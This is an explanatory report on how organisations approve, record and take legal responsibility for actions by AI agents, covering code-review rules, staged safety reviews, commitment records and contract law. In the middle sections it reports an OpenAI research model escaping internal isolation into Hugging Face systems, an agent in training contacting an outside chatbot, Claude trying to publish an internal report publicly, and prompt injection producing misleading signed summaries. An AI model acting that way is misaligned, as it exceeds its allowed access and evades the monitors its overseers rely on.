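A second reply is to have someone other than the person who asked for a piece of work approve it. This is an old principle in purchasing, and GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, applies it to software written by Copilot, its AI assistant. When a developer asks Copilot for a change, Copilot writes it and submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Many organisations require at least one approval before the change can be added. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer's own approval of a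 Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. An earlier version of the page explains that this applies to the person who asked for the change.

The rule makes sense because the requester is partly the author. She has already decided that she wants the change and may have spent an hour steering Copilot towards it. A colleague has less invested in the change but may have twenty other pull requests waiting, so having someone else review it helps with bias without giving anyone more time.

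GitHub has since let software give the approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on and choose which files Copilot may approve. Like a human reviewer's approval, Copilot's lapses if someone adds new code, so it remains tied to the code that Copilot examined. GitHub says a review usually takes less than 30 seconds.

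Requiring Copilot's approval can hold up a change until software has examined it, and Copilot may well find bugs that a hurried colleague would miss. But its approval does not give the organisation a named person who looked at the code and will answer for it. The administrator who switched the feature on comes closest, but that person approved a policy, much as someone at the hospital approved a $12,000 cap. GitHub does not say in the announcement whether Copilot may approve changes that its own coding agent wrote. If it may, an organisation that requires one approval could accept code that no person had reviewed other than the one who requested it, whose approval doesn't count.

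Organisations can relax other checks too. When Copilot submits code, a person normally has to click a button before automated jobs such as tests run on it, because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March, administrators have been able to skip this step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges the security risk and explains that waiting for the click slows the work.

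OpenAI has taken separation further by using outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes arrangements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which matter because an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI is not entirely separate from it.

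### Fewer and weightier approvals

The most promising reply is to ask people for fewer decisions and make each one worth their attention. Claude Code's users already reject whole plans far more often than single actions. Kai, an engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses the automatic check for all his own coding and usually has three or four sessions running at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each step himself, because the result affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

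Reducing the number of approvals is not enough, because each decision also has to come with enough information for a person to judge it. A user who tells Claude Code to allow every command has made only one decision, but it covers every command and required no review.

Approving a plan also leaves gaps. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had approved the internal upload would have had no reason to expect this. An automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Weightier approvals therefore work best when software monitors the work between them and can pause it to ask the user.

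OpenAI is trying to apply this approach to its own models. It tightened its rules after one of its research models escaped the company's internal isolation in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, deployment to staff and deployment to customers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the model and the safeguards around it must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

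The reviews do not replace checks on individual actions. OpenAI says strict controls are needed during research partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at one by one. Software monitors them, and people step in when it raises an alarm. On 20 September an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

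It is harder to decide what the reviewers should receive. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI said it was still working towards safety cases, and that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they already are in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

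A safety case is more useful to a reviewer than a form marked "approved", because someone who disagrees with the decision can identify the step in the argument that fails. But a reviewer can fail to read a 300-page document carefully, just as they can with a hundred prompts. It is also less clear who is responsible for the decision. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal safety advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If a release goes badly, it may be hard to say which member of either group vouched for it.

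### Asking for evidence of understanding

An organisation can also ask signers to demonstrate that they understand the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. It introduced several new rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems, even for people who don't understand the problem or the solution, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers worried that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, and that reviewers would have too many submissions to handle. The two previous conferences had received about 800 papers each. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665.

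The STOC call for papers allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use. All listed authors must be human and are responsible for the paper, and nobody may be listed on more than five papers. Reviewers can see the names, partly because the organisers think authors should be willing to stand behind their work. These rules resemble the kernel's, and an author could comply with all of them without understanding any of the paper.

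The video is meant to catch such authors. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear on screen for about 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing, but not to give the talk. If they don't upload a video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

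This is much better evidence than a signature, because it's hard to explain a proof for twenty minutes without having thought about it. It isn't conclusive, because an author could read out a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. The rule may also penalise people who understand their work well but speak badly.

It doesn't remove the problem of volume either. At 20 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take 555 hours to watch once, or more than five hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch the videos, but they can turn to one when they suspect that the authors don't understand the paper. The committee in effect checks a selection, while every author has to prepare as though someone will watch.

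## What an attributable commitment record contains

A company that asks its staff for fewer and better approvals will still have agents taking many actions that nobody signs. When one of those actions leads to a dispute, such as the finance office's refusal to pay for the batteries ordered at 02:14, the two sides could disagree about any of the following:

- Authentication: which key or account sent the order. The log line gives "purchasing-svc".
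- Authorisation: whether that account had permission to place this order, with this price, quantity and supplier.
- Attribution: whose act the order was.
- Accountability: who has to explain the order, perhaps the manager who set the $12,000 cap.
- Liability: who bears the cost if the order was a mistake.

Settling one of these points can leave the others open. A thief who copies the hospital's secret key will pass authentication without any authority. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent with a valid credential may still lack the authority for a particular request, such as an order to a fourth supplier. The manager may have to explain an order that the hospital pays for.

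### Two meanings of attribution

Attribution is the most ambiguous of these terms, because UNCITRAL has used it in two senses. In the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, it means linking a message to one person rather than another. For example, the hospital might say that a fraudster sent the order in its name. The 1996 rules also affect who bears the loss, because they sometimes let the recipient rely on a message that turns out to have come from an unauthorised person.

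UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting uses "attribution" to mean linking a system's output to a person rather than to the system itself. This sense is relevant if the finance office admits that the order came from the hospital's own agent but says that the software, not the hospital, placed it. The guide treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so some person or organisation must be behind the output. It separates attribution from authentication and liability, but describes attribution as usually the first step in deciding who is liable.

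To support attribution in both senses, a record should contain evidence that the order came from the hospital and not an impostor, and should identify the hospital as the agent's principal.

Accountability requires more than a record of what an agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Forty clearly described how the agent used tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of its actions. But a record that an agent called an API doesn't show who authorised the call, whether anyone checked the result, or what happens if someone disputes it. The documents were mostly written to explain what agents can do, so they may understate the controls companies have in place.

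### Debtors, creditors and conditions

An act can be attributed to the hospital without committing it to anything. If the agent asks a supplier for a price, the hospital doesn't owe anyone money. Researchers working on multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, have a fairly precise account of what a commitment adds.

Munindar Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) defines a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p), in which the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p. G is the group whose rules apply and which can settle disputes between x and y. For example, a seller on eBay owes a buyer the goods, and eBay may penalise a seller who doesn't send them.

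Most business commitments also depend on something else happening first. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later review, therefore treats commitments as conditional by default. Once the supplier has accepted the battery order, the hospital's side of the deal looks like this:

```
debtor:     the hospital
creditor:   the supplier
if:         400 batteries arrive by Friday
then:       the hospital pays $11,800
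```

The state of the commitment changes with events. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a commitment starts as conditional and expires if its condition fails, for example if Friday passes without a delivery. If the batteries arrive, the commitment becomes "detached", meaning that payment is due. It is then satisfied if the hospital pays and violated if it backs out.

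Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on commitments. A debtor can create a commitment, discharge it by doing what it promised, or cancel it if the group's rules permit. A creditor can release the debtor. Delegation moves the duty to a new debtor, as when a parent company takes over a hospital's bills, and assignment moves the benefit to a new creditor, as when a supplier sells its unpaid invoices to a bank. The group can also release the debtor, or delegate or assign the commitment. A record that stops when the commitment is created would miss these later changes.

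This account is useful for software for two reasons. First, commitments are public relationships that can exist whatever either party believes or intends, so the hospital can owe $11,800 without anyone having to establish what the agent "meant". Second, Singh distinguishes practical commitments, to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, to the truth of a claim. This is close to the difference between assent and certification. The order is a practical commitment, and the storekeeper's delivery note is a dialectical one.

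Agents often fail to track these relationships. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put six language models in simulated office chats. The agent promised a colleague that it would do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when the agenda was final, and then someone told it not to. Only that colleague, or someone she or company policy had authorised, could release the agent from its promise.

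Without a written policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when another colleague with no authority to cancel it said to do so. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. In 69% of runs, it carried out the promise after the person owed it had cancelled, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few turns earlier.

The two mistakes also needed different remedies. Reminding a model whom it owed the promise to made it less likely to obey the wrong person, but did not stop it from carrying out cancelled promises. To stop doing that, it needed to know whether the promise was still in force. When the agents kept their own ledger of commitments, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled promises. The chats were scripted and the promises were small, but the results are a good reason to record both the creditor and the commitment's current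 state, since a purchasing agent could make either mistake with an $11,800 order.

Cryptographers use "commitment" in a different sense, for a way of fixing a value while hiding it. The hospital could combine its $30 price cap with a long random number, hash the result and give the supplier the hash. The random number stops the supplier from finding the cap by hashing every plausible price until one matches. If the hospital later reveals both numbers, the supplier can recompute the hash and confirm that the cap hasn't changed. This sort of commitment doesn't oblige the hospital to do anything, but it could be useful inside a record, because the hospital may want to prove its limits later without telling a supplier how much it was willing to pay.

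### The fields of the record

Each field of the record should help settle a dispute that could plausibly arise. The table shows these fields for the battery order, with some invented details.

| Field | Entry for the battery order | Dispute left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The hospital | The finance office says the order was the software's doing, or its vendor's. |
| Agent and version | Purchasing agent 4.1, with its model, tools and approval rules | An update that week changed how the agent chose suppliers, and nobody knows which version placed the order. |
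| Authority and limits | A technician's instruction and a manager's caps, both entered on Monday: 400 by Friday, three named suppliers, $30 each, $12,000 in all | The finance office says the cap was $10,000 that night. |
| Exact action | Order for 400 batteries at $29.50, total $11,800, delivery by Friday | The supplier invoices at $31. |
| Counterparty | Supplier B | A sister company that isn't on the approved list asks for the money. |
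| Time | Tuesday, 02:14 | The supplier says a price rise took effect before the order. |
| What was shown to whom | The manager saw the caps. Nobody at the hospital saw the order before it went. The supplier saw the order but not the caps. | An auditor blames the manager for approving an order she never saw. |
| Outcome | Supplier accepted at 02:14; storekeeper counted 400 on Thursday; invoice unpaid | The two sides disagree about whether payment is due. |

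Some existing designs have many of these fields. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed token that travels with a task. The token identifies the person who authorised the task, states its purpose and limits, and by default expires after 24 hours. Each agent that handles the task adds an entry. The token has no separate field for the counterparty or the outcome, and it records limits without enforcing them.

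The entries in Dalugoda's token also show why the exact action needs its own field. Each entry contains a short written summary of what the agent did. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page could trick a legitimate agent into writing a misleading summary, and the signature on it would still be valid. Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol can't detect this. Storing the order itself, or at least its hash, is safer.

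*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers what an organisation would need to back up the claim that the agent it deployed is the one it documented. The record of each run has to identify the agent's version, which includes the model, the definitions of its tools, and every control then in force, such as an approval gate. Otherwise, if someone relaxed the approval rule on Monday, Tuesday's order would appear to come from the same agent as last month's. Draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, covers how to document datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

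The counterparty and outcome fields have a different weakness. The hospital writes them, so the supplier has little reason to trust the hospital's record that the supplier accepted a price of $29.50. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key. Even someone who controlled the agent and rewrote all its logs could not forge the supplier's receipt. The scheme requires at least some services to be honest, since a supplier and an operator who collude can invent a transaction.

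A receipt is only a claim that an action happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature proves that the organisation committed itself to the record's accuracy, which in Singh's terms is a dialectical commitment, but the paper notes that it doesn't prove the action happened. If the hospital and the supplier each sign an account of the order and the two accounts match, a court has much better evidence than either account alone would provide.

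The more complete a record is, the more it exposes the people named in it. Dalugoda suggests using an opaque identifier, such as a staff number that only the hospital can look up. This seems a sensible compromise for purchasing, because the supplier mainly needs to know that the hospital owes the money, while the hospital's auditors need to find the manager. But if the hospital is slow or unwilling to look up the number, an outsider can't identify the person behind the order.

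An organisation that records none of this in advance may still be able to reconstruct what happened if a dispute arises. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), investigators can trace individual incidents using platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal process. This is hard to do at scale, because every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and a single operator may run many agents at once. For a hospital that disputes one invoice a year, investigating afterwards may well be cheaper, but it works only if the evidence has survived. If the purchasing system overwrote the old cap when someone raised it, no investigator can recover it from the log line.

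### A formal definition of agent non-repudiation

Non-repudiation means that someone who did something can't credibly deny it later. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) defines a version of it for agents. The paper mainly addresses researchers who invent or alter results, but the same problem arises when an agent or its operator gives a false account of what the agent did.

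The definition starts with a designation D, a rule that picks out which actions the system must account for. These might include tool calls, file writes and messages. For every action x<sub>k</sub> that an agent carries out and that D selects, the record must contain an entry that binds together:

1. the identity of the agent that performed x<sub>k</sub>;
2. the content of x<sub>k</sub>, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
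3. the position of x<sub>k</sub> in the order of the session.

After the session ends, nobody, including the agent's operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

Keita and Homan also require the record to be complete, meaning that no selected action may take effect before its entry is in place. Otherwise, an agent could act without creating an entry, even if existing entries were protected. Instructing the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this requirement, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Keita and Homan's system, K-Veritas, places a recording step between the agent and its tools, so an order can't go out until the system has logged it.

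The guarantee is, in their words, "exactly as broad as D". Suppose the hospital's D covers purchase orders but not messages. At 02:14 the agent orders the batteries for Friday, and at 02:20 it sends the supplier a message accepting delivery on Monday instead. The record contains the order but not the message. It meets the definition, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide whether the supplier delivered late. K-Veritas fixes D at the start of a session, so an operator can't narrow it afterwards to hide something embarrassing, but the definition doesn't prevent the operator from choosing a narrow D to begin with. Anyone relying on the record should therefore check D first.

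Even with a broad D, the definition covers only part of what the hospital needs. It requires the agent's identity, but not the principal's identity, the authority for an action or the limits of that authority. The finance office could accept that purchasing agent 4.1 placed the order and still deny that anyone had authorised it. The hospital would also have to log changes to its limits, because a manager who raises the cap the next morning is not an agent in the session. Putting these changes in the same ordered record would let anyone see which cap was in force when the agent placed the order, even if they didn't trust the clock.

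Completeness guarantees that every order that goes out has an entry, but an entry doesn't prove that the order reached the supplier, since the connection might fail just after the system writes it. The supplier's signed receipt would show that the order arrived.

### How many organisations keep such records

A survey suggests that many organisations can't yet reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system, which is much simpler than recording the eight fields above. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 (*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Only 28% said that their organisation could reliably do this across all environments. Another 46% said it could in some environments, 9% said it could not do so at all, and 16% were unsure.

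Because of the words "or system", an organisation that could trace the battery order only to "purchasing-svc" might reasonably have counted itself among the 28%. The Alliance's article also says that many organisations can't map an agent's actions to a human sponsor. That test is stricter, so fewer organisations would probably pass it. Strata Identity, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, sells identity software and benefits if companies worry about the answers. The results are also more than a year old.

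The Cloud Security Alliance ran a second survey, with 228 respondents, in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. The Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reported that 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) gives the wording as "very clearly", so the 68% may include people who can usually tell. It also reports that 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and that 31% said agents sometimes operated under a human user's identity. In that last case, a log could mislead by naming a person who did nothing.

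*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, digitally signed each request it sent to a website. The signature lets the site confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which user asked for it or what limits that user set. Six of the agents were designed to look like an ordinary person's web browser.

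Records for the agents' users were more common. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Some agents may keep better records than the index suggests, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, did not test the products, and received substantive comments from only four companies.

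Some model providers also sign their models' output, but mainly for their own use. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google provide signatures that cover a model's tool calls or reasoning, which let the provider confirm that nobody has tampered with its model's earlier output. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a follow-up request if a required signature is missing. A supplier who receives an order can't use these signatures to check where the order came from, and *Beyond Training* concludes that making this possible would require further technical specification.

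## Who is bound when software makes the contract

Even with a complete record of the 02:14 order, a court would need to apply contract law to decide whether the hospital owes the supplier $11,800. Under contract law, two parties usually make a deal by expressing their will to each other, one by making an offer and the other by accepting it. The purchasing agent has no will to express, and nobody at the hospital read the order before it went out. If the supplier also uses software to accept orders, nobody there read it either. The hospital's finance office could therefore argue that two computers exchanged messages and no one agreed to anything.

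This argument will usually fail. The drafters of American state law rejected it in 1999, and UNCITRAL rejected it in 2024 in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adapt for their own legislation. It is less clear why the order binds the hospital, and the reason can matter when an agent goes outside its limits.

### Tool, agent or legal person

The usual explanation is that software is a tool. The official commentary to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the American states, states that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". UNCITRAL agrees. Its rule on recognising automated contracts refers to a system's "actions" and avoids the word "decision" so as not to imply that software has a will.

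But the purchasing agent composed the order itself, whereas a fax machine only sends an order that a person has already composed. Somebody approved three suppliers and a maximum price, but nobody chose Supplier B or the price of $29.50. The 1999 commentary assumed that software could only follow its preset programming. It anticipated programs that learn from experience and left courts to adapt the definition if they arrived. Kis (2004) argued in *Contracts and Electronic Agents* that existing principles did not provide a suitable legal framework for contracts concluded by software. UNCITRAL acknowledges that advances in AI have renewed the debate over systems that can respond differently to the same input, because their output is harder to regard as an expression of the user's will.

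One reply is to look for the hospital's will earlier. According to the 1999 commentary, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". A bidder who tells an online auction site to bid up to $50 for her never chooses to bid $41, but she has agreed in advance to pay it. Likewise, the technician and the manager agreed on Monday to any order within the limits they entered. This is convincing for the battery order, but it would be less convincing if the agent had bought from a fourth supplier, because nobody had ever agreed to that.

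Another approach is to treat the software like a human agent, such as the hospital's buyer. Under the law of agency, a buyer's order binds the hospital if she had authority to place it, and sometimes if she lacked that authority but the hospital had led the supplier to believe she had it. A court could apply the same tests to the software's order to a fourth supplier. American statutes call such programs "electronic agents", but the commentary treats them only as tools.

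Agency law fits software poorly because it assumes the agent is a person. A human buyer accepts the role and owes duties to her employer, and if she claims authority she lacks, the supplier may be able to sue her. Software cannot accept a role, owe duties or be sued. A court could drop those parts of the law and keep the rules on authority, but it would then be asking what the hospital did and what the supplier reasonably believed, which it could ask without calling the software an agent.

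The most radical proposal is to make the software a legal person, like a company, so that it could own money, make contracts and be sued. The software could then be bound by a deal even if no human had agreed to it. But the supplier who delivered $11,800 of batteries might then be owed the money by software that had none, while the hospital kept the batteries. Lawmakers could require a fund or insurance behind each agent, but someone would still have to decide how much was enough and who should pay for it. UNCITRAL rejects the idea. Of the parties to the cases below, Air Canada came closest to relying on it, and it lost.

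### The American statutes

The 1999 Act defines an electronic agent broadly enough to cover the hospital's purchasing agent and a good deal of older technology. The commentary's main example is a car maker whose computer orders parts when preset conditions are met. The supplier's computer then confirms the order and arranges the shipment within preset limits, and nobody at either company needs to look at the order.

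Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". It also covers contracts between an electronic agent and a person, such as someone buying a book from a website. The commentary explains that the section defeats any claim that a contract cannot exist because no human intended it when it was formed. The section removes only that objection, and ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance.

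Section 9 connects the order to the hospital. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", which the other side may prove in any manner. The commentary includes acts that the person carries out through an employee or through software, and gives three examples of a purchase order:

- A person types her own name on an order that she sends by email.
- An employee types the person's name on the order, with authority to do so.
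- The person's computer, which she has programmed to order goods in response to stock data, issues an order with her name on it.

The Act treats all three alike. The last closely resembles the hospital's order, except that the computer in the example puts a name or other identifying information on what it sends. If the 02:14 order reached the supplier under only the name "purchasing-svc", the supplier would need some other way to connect it to the hospital. The commentary suggests several, including the parties' past dealings and the use of a cryptographic key.

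A digital signature would help here, particularly if the hospital claimed that a hacker had sent the order. But the Act doesn't presume that a record is genuine because it passed a security check. The check is evidence, and the strength of the method affects only its weight. Using a secret key also doesn't always count as signing. The Act defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record", and according to the commentary, someone may use a key merely to gain access to a system. For the battery order, the intent would have to come from whoever set the agent up to sign orders for the hospital.

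Under section 15 of the Act, a supplier generally receives an order when it enters the system the supplier uses for orders, in a form that the system can process, even if it arrives in the middle of the night and no individual knows about it. Under section 10, a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering through a seller's software may be able to undo the order if the software gave her no opportunity to correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, follow the rules on returning the goods and not have benefited from them. Because section 10 covers only errors made by individuals, the hospital could not use it if its own agent typed the extra zero.

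The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces the model wording on contracts between electronic agents, so a Massachusetts court would start from the text quoted above.

Congress passed a matching rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the US Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A court may not deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person to be bound. The clause does not explain when an action is attributable, so a supplier relying on it would have to find that answer in other law, most often the state's own. A state that adopts the 1999 Act may apply it instead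 of the federal rule for purposes of state law, so the federal clause probably matters most in New York, which has not adopted that Act.

### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL wrote its model law knowing that the parties often use software they neither built nor run. The law covers any computer system that can act without needing a person to review or intervene, even if a company has an employee watch it. It applies both to simple rule-following programs and to systems whose output nobody can predict exactly.

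Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. The same rule applies to individual actions, such as accepting an offer or rejecting an insurance claim. As in the American statutes, the contract can still fail for other reasons. If the hospital and the supplier had agreed that a buyer must confirm every order, the supplier could not use article 5 to avoid that requirement. Under article 6, a contract may consist of computer code or refer to changing information, such as a market price.

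Article 7 determines to whom the action is attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies between them. They might set it out in a long-term supply contract, or accept an online marketplace's rule that every order placed through a hospital's account counts as the hospital's. Otherwise, the model law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person need not have known about the particular action, and cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. However, a separate, optional article may limit what the other party can do with an unexpected result.

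The model law can establish that the order was the hospital's without establishing what the hospital knew when the agent placed it. Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew or intended, and UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to apply them to software. One suggestion, similar to the American commentary, was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone used it. UNCITRAL decided against a rule because legal requirements vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

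Under article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule isn't excused solely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intends this to cover broken contracts too. If the hospital's payment software failed to pay the supplier, the hospital would still be in breach.

The model law does not require anyone to keep a record of what the software did. UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information such as the system's operating logs and the identity of whoever deployed it, but article 9 only preserves disclosure duties that exist under other laws. A supplier may therefore have a good claim against the hospital but lack the evidence to prove it.

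### When a vendor runs the agent

Suppose a software vendor hosts the purchasing agent and the hospital pays a monthly subscription. The finance office can now argue that the order was the vendor's. UNCITRAL's guide lists five factors that may help a court find the person with the strongest link to the action. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Factor | The battery order |
|---|---|
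| Who deployed the system | The vendor hosts it, but the hospital put it to work on its own purchasing. |
| Who controlled the settings and the action | The hospital set the quantity, deadline, suppliers and price caps. The vendor controls the model and how it ranks suppliers. |
| Who benefits | The hospital gets the batteries. The vendor gets its usual subscription fee. |
| Nature and purpose of the contract | A supply of batteries for the hospital's infusion pumps. |
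| Trade usage and past practice | The supplier has filled orders from the hospital before and sent it the invoices. |

The hospital has the stronger link on almost every count. The finance office's best argument is that the vendor controlled the ranking, but that probably isn't enough, because the hospital decided what to buy and which sellers the agent could use.

The answer could change if the vendor pooled the needs of twenty hospitals, bought batteries at prices it negotiated and resold them. The vendor would then be using the agent for its own purchases, and the supplier would have to send its invoice to the vendor.

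A third possibility is that a regional purchasing office uses the agent on the hospital's behalf. Article 7 would then attribute the order to the office, and the ordinary law of agency would determine whether the office had bound the hospital. The model law affects neither the law of agency nor any claim between the hospital and its vendor. If a fault in the ranking made the agent overpay, the hospital might have to pay the supplier first and then try to recover the difference under its subscription contract.

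### A footer and a chatbot

Courts have started to deal with automatic messages, though in cases quite different from the battery order. *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), in the County Court at Manchester, arose from a dispute between Christine Rees and her neighbours over access to her small plot on Lake Windermere. In March 2018 the two sides' solicitors agreed by email that the neighbours would buy the plot for £175,000, but Rees later tried to reopen the dispute. English law requires both sides to sign a contract for the sale of land, and she argued that her solicitor, David Tear, had never signed because Microsoft Outlook had added his name to the email automatically.

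Judge Pearce held that Tear had signed. The test was whether the name was included with "authenticating intent", meaning an intention to associate the sender with the contents. Somebody had deliberately set up the footer, Tear knew it would appear, and he had typed "Many thanks" just above it. The recipient could not tell an automatic footer from a name Tear had typed himself. The judge noted that the European Union's definition of an electronic signature also depends on purpose, since it covers data "used by the signatory to sign". He ordered the sale to go ahead.

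The judgment supports the idea that a person can sign in advance by setting a rule that adds their name to later messages. But Tear wrote the email himself, on terms his client had authorised, and only his name was added automatically. At 02:14 the software also chose the terms and when to send them, so the supplier would be asking a court to extend the reasoning much further. The judgment also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a county court.

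In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), software wrote the disputed message. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis. The airline then refused a refund because its policy ruled out applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

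Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

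Moffatt won on a claim that Air Canada had carelessly given out misleading information, not on a claim for breach of contract. The tribunal did not decide that a chatbot can make a binding promise, and Air Canada did not tell it what kind of software the chatbot was. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

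Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so there was little room to dispute its wording. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, and the tribunal would not accept its account of them without proof.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has since barred an argument similar to Air Canada's. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

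An unpaid supplier would normally sue on the contract, so the law is more relevant to any harm that follows the purchase. Suppose the agent bought counterfeit batteries, an infusion pump failed and a patient was injured. Neither a Californian hospital nor the vendor could answer the patient's claim by saying that the agent chose the batteries by itself. But each could still dispute that the batteries caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or try to show that the other was more at fault. A record of who approved the supplier, and which version of the agent chose it, would then be useful to the patient, the hospital and the vendor.

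### Agreeing on the answer in advance

It is unclear whether any country has enacted the 2024 model law. By comparison, more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce by the time the 2024 law appeared. In May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner expected such legislation to take time because lawmakers probably have more urgent priorities. Their draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (2026), therefore offers terms that businesses can put into their own contracts in the meantime. The European Law Institute, which proposes legal reforms, is developing the terms with UNCITRAL but had not approved this draft.

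Before their software traded any batteries, a hospital and a supplier using the draft would agree not to challenge an order solely because no authorised person had supervised the software. Each would bear the legal effects of what its own system did in any matter where it would otherwise have acted itself. The parties would also choose one of the draft's four ways of handling unexpected outcomes. They could agree on limits within which each system must operate, and each would then warrant that it had configured its system to match.

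These promises apply to "eligible" systems, which the parties define. They might list particular products, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. They also choose what happens if one side uses an ineligible system. They can leave the order to the general law instead of the agreed terms, or treat the use of the system as a breach of contract. The strictest option makes the side that used the system bear the effects of the order and compensate the other side for any losses.

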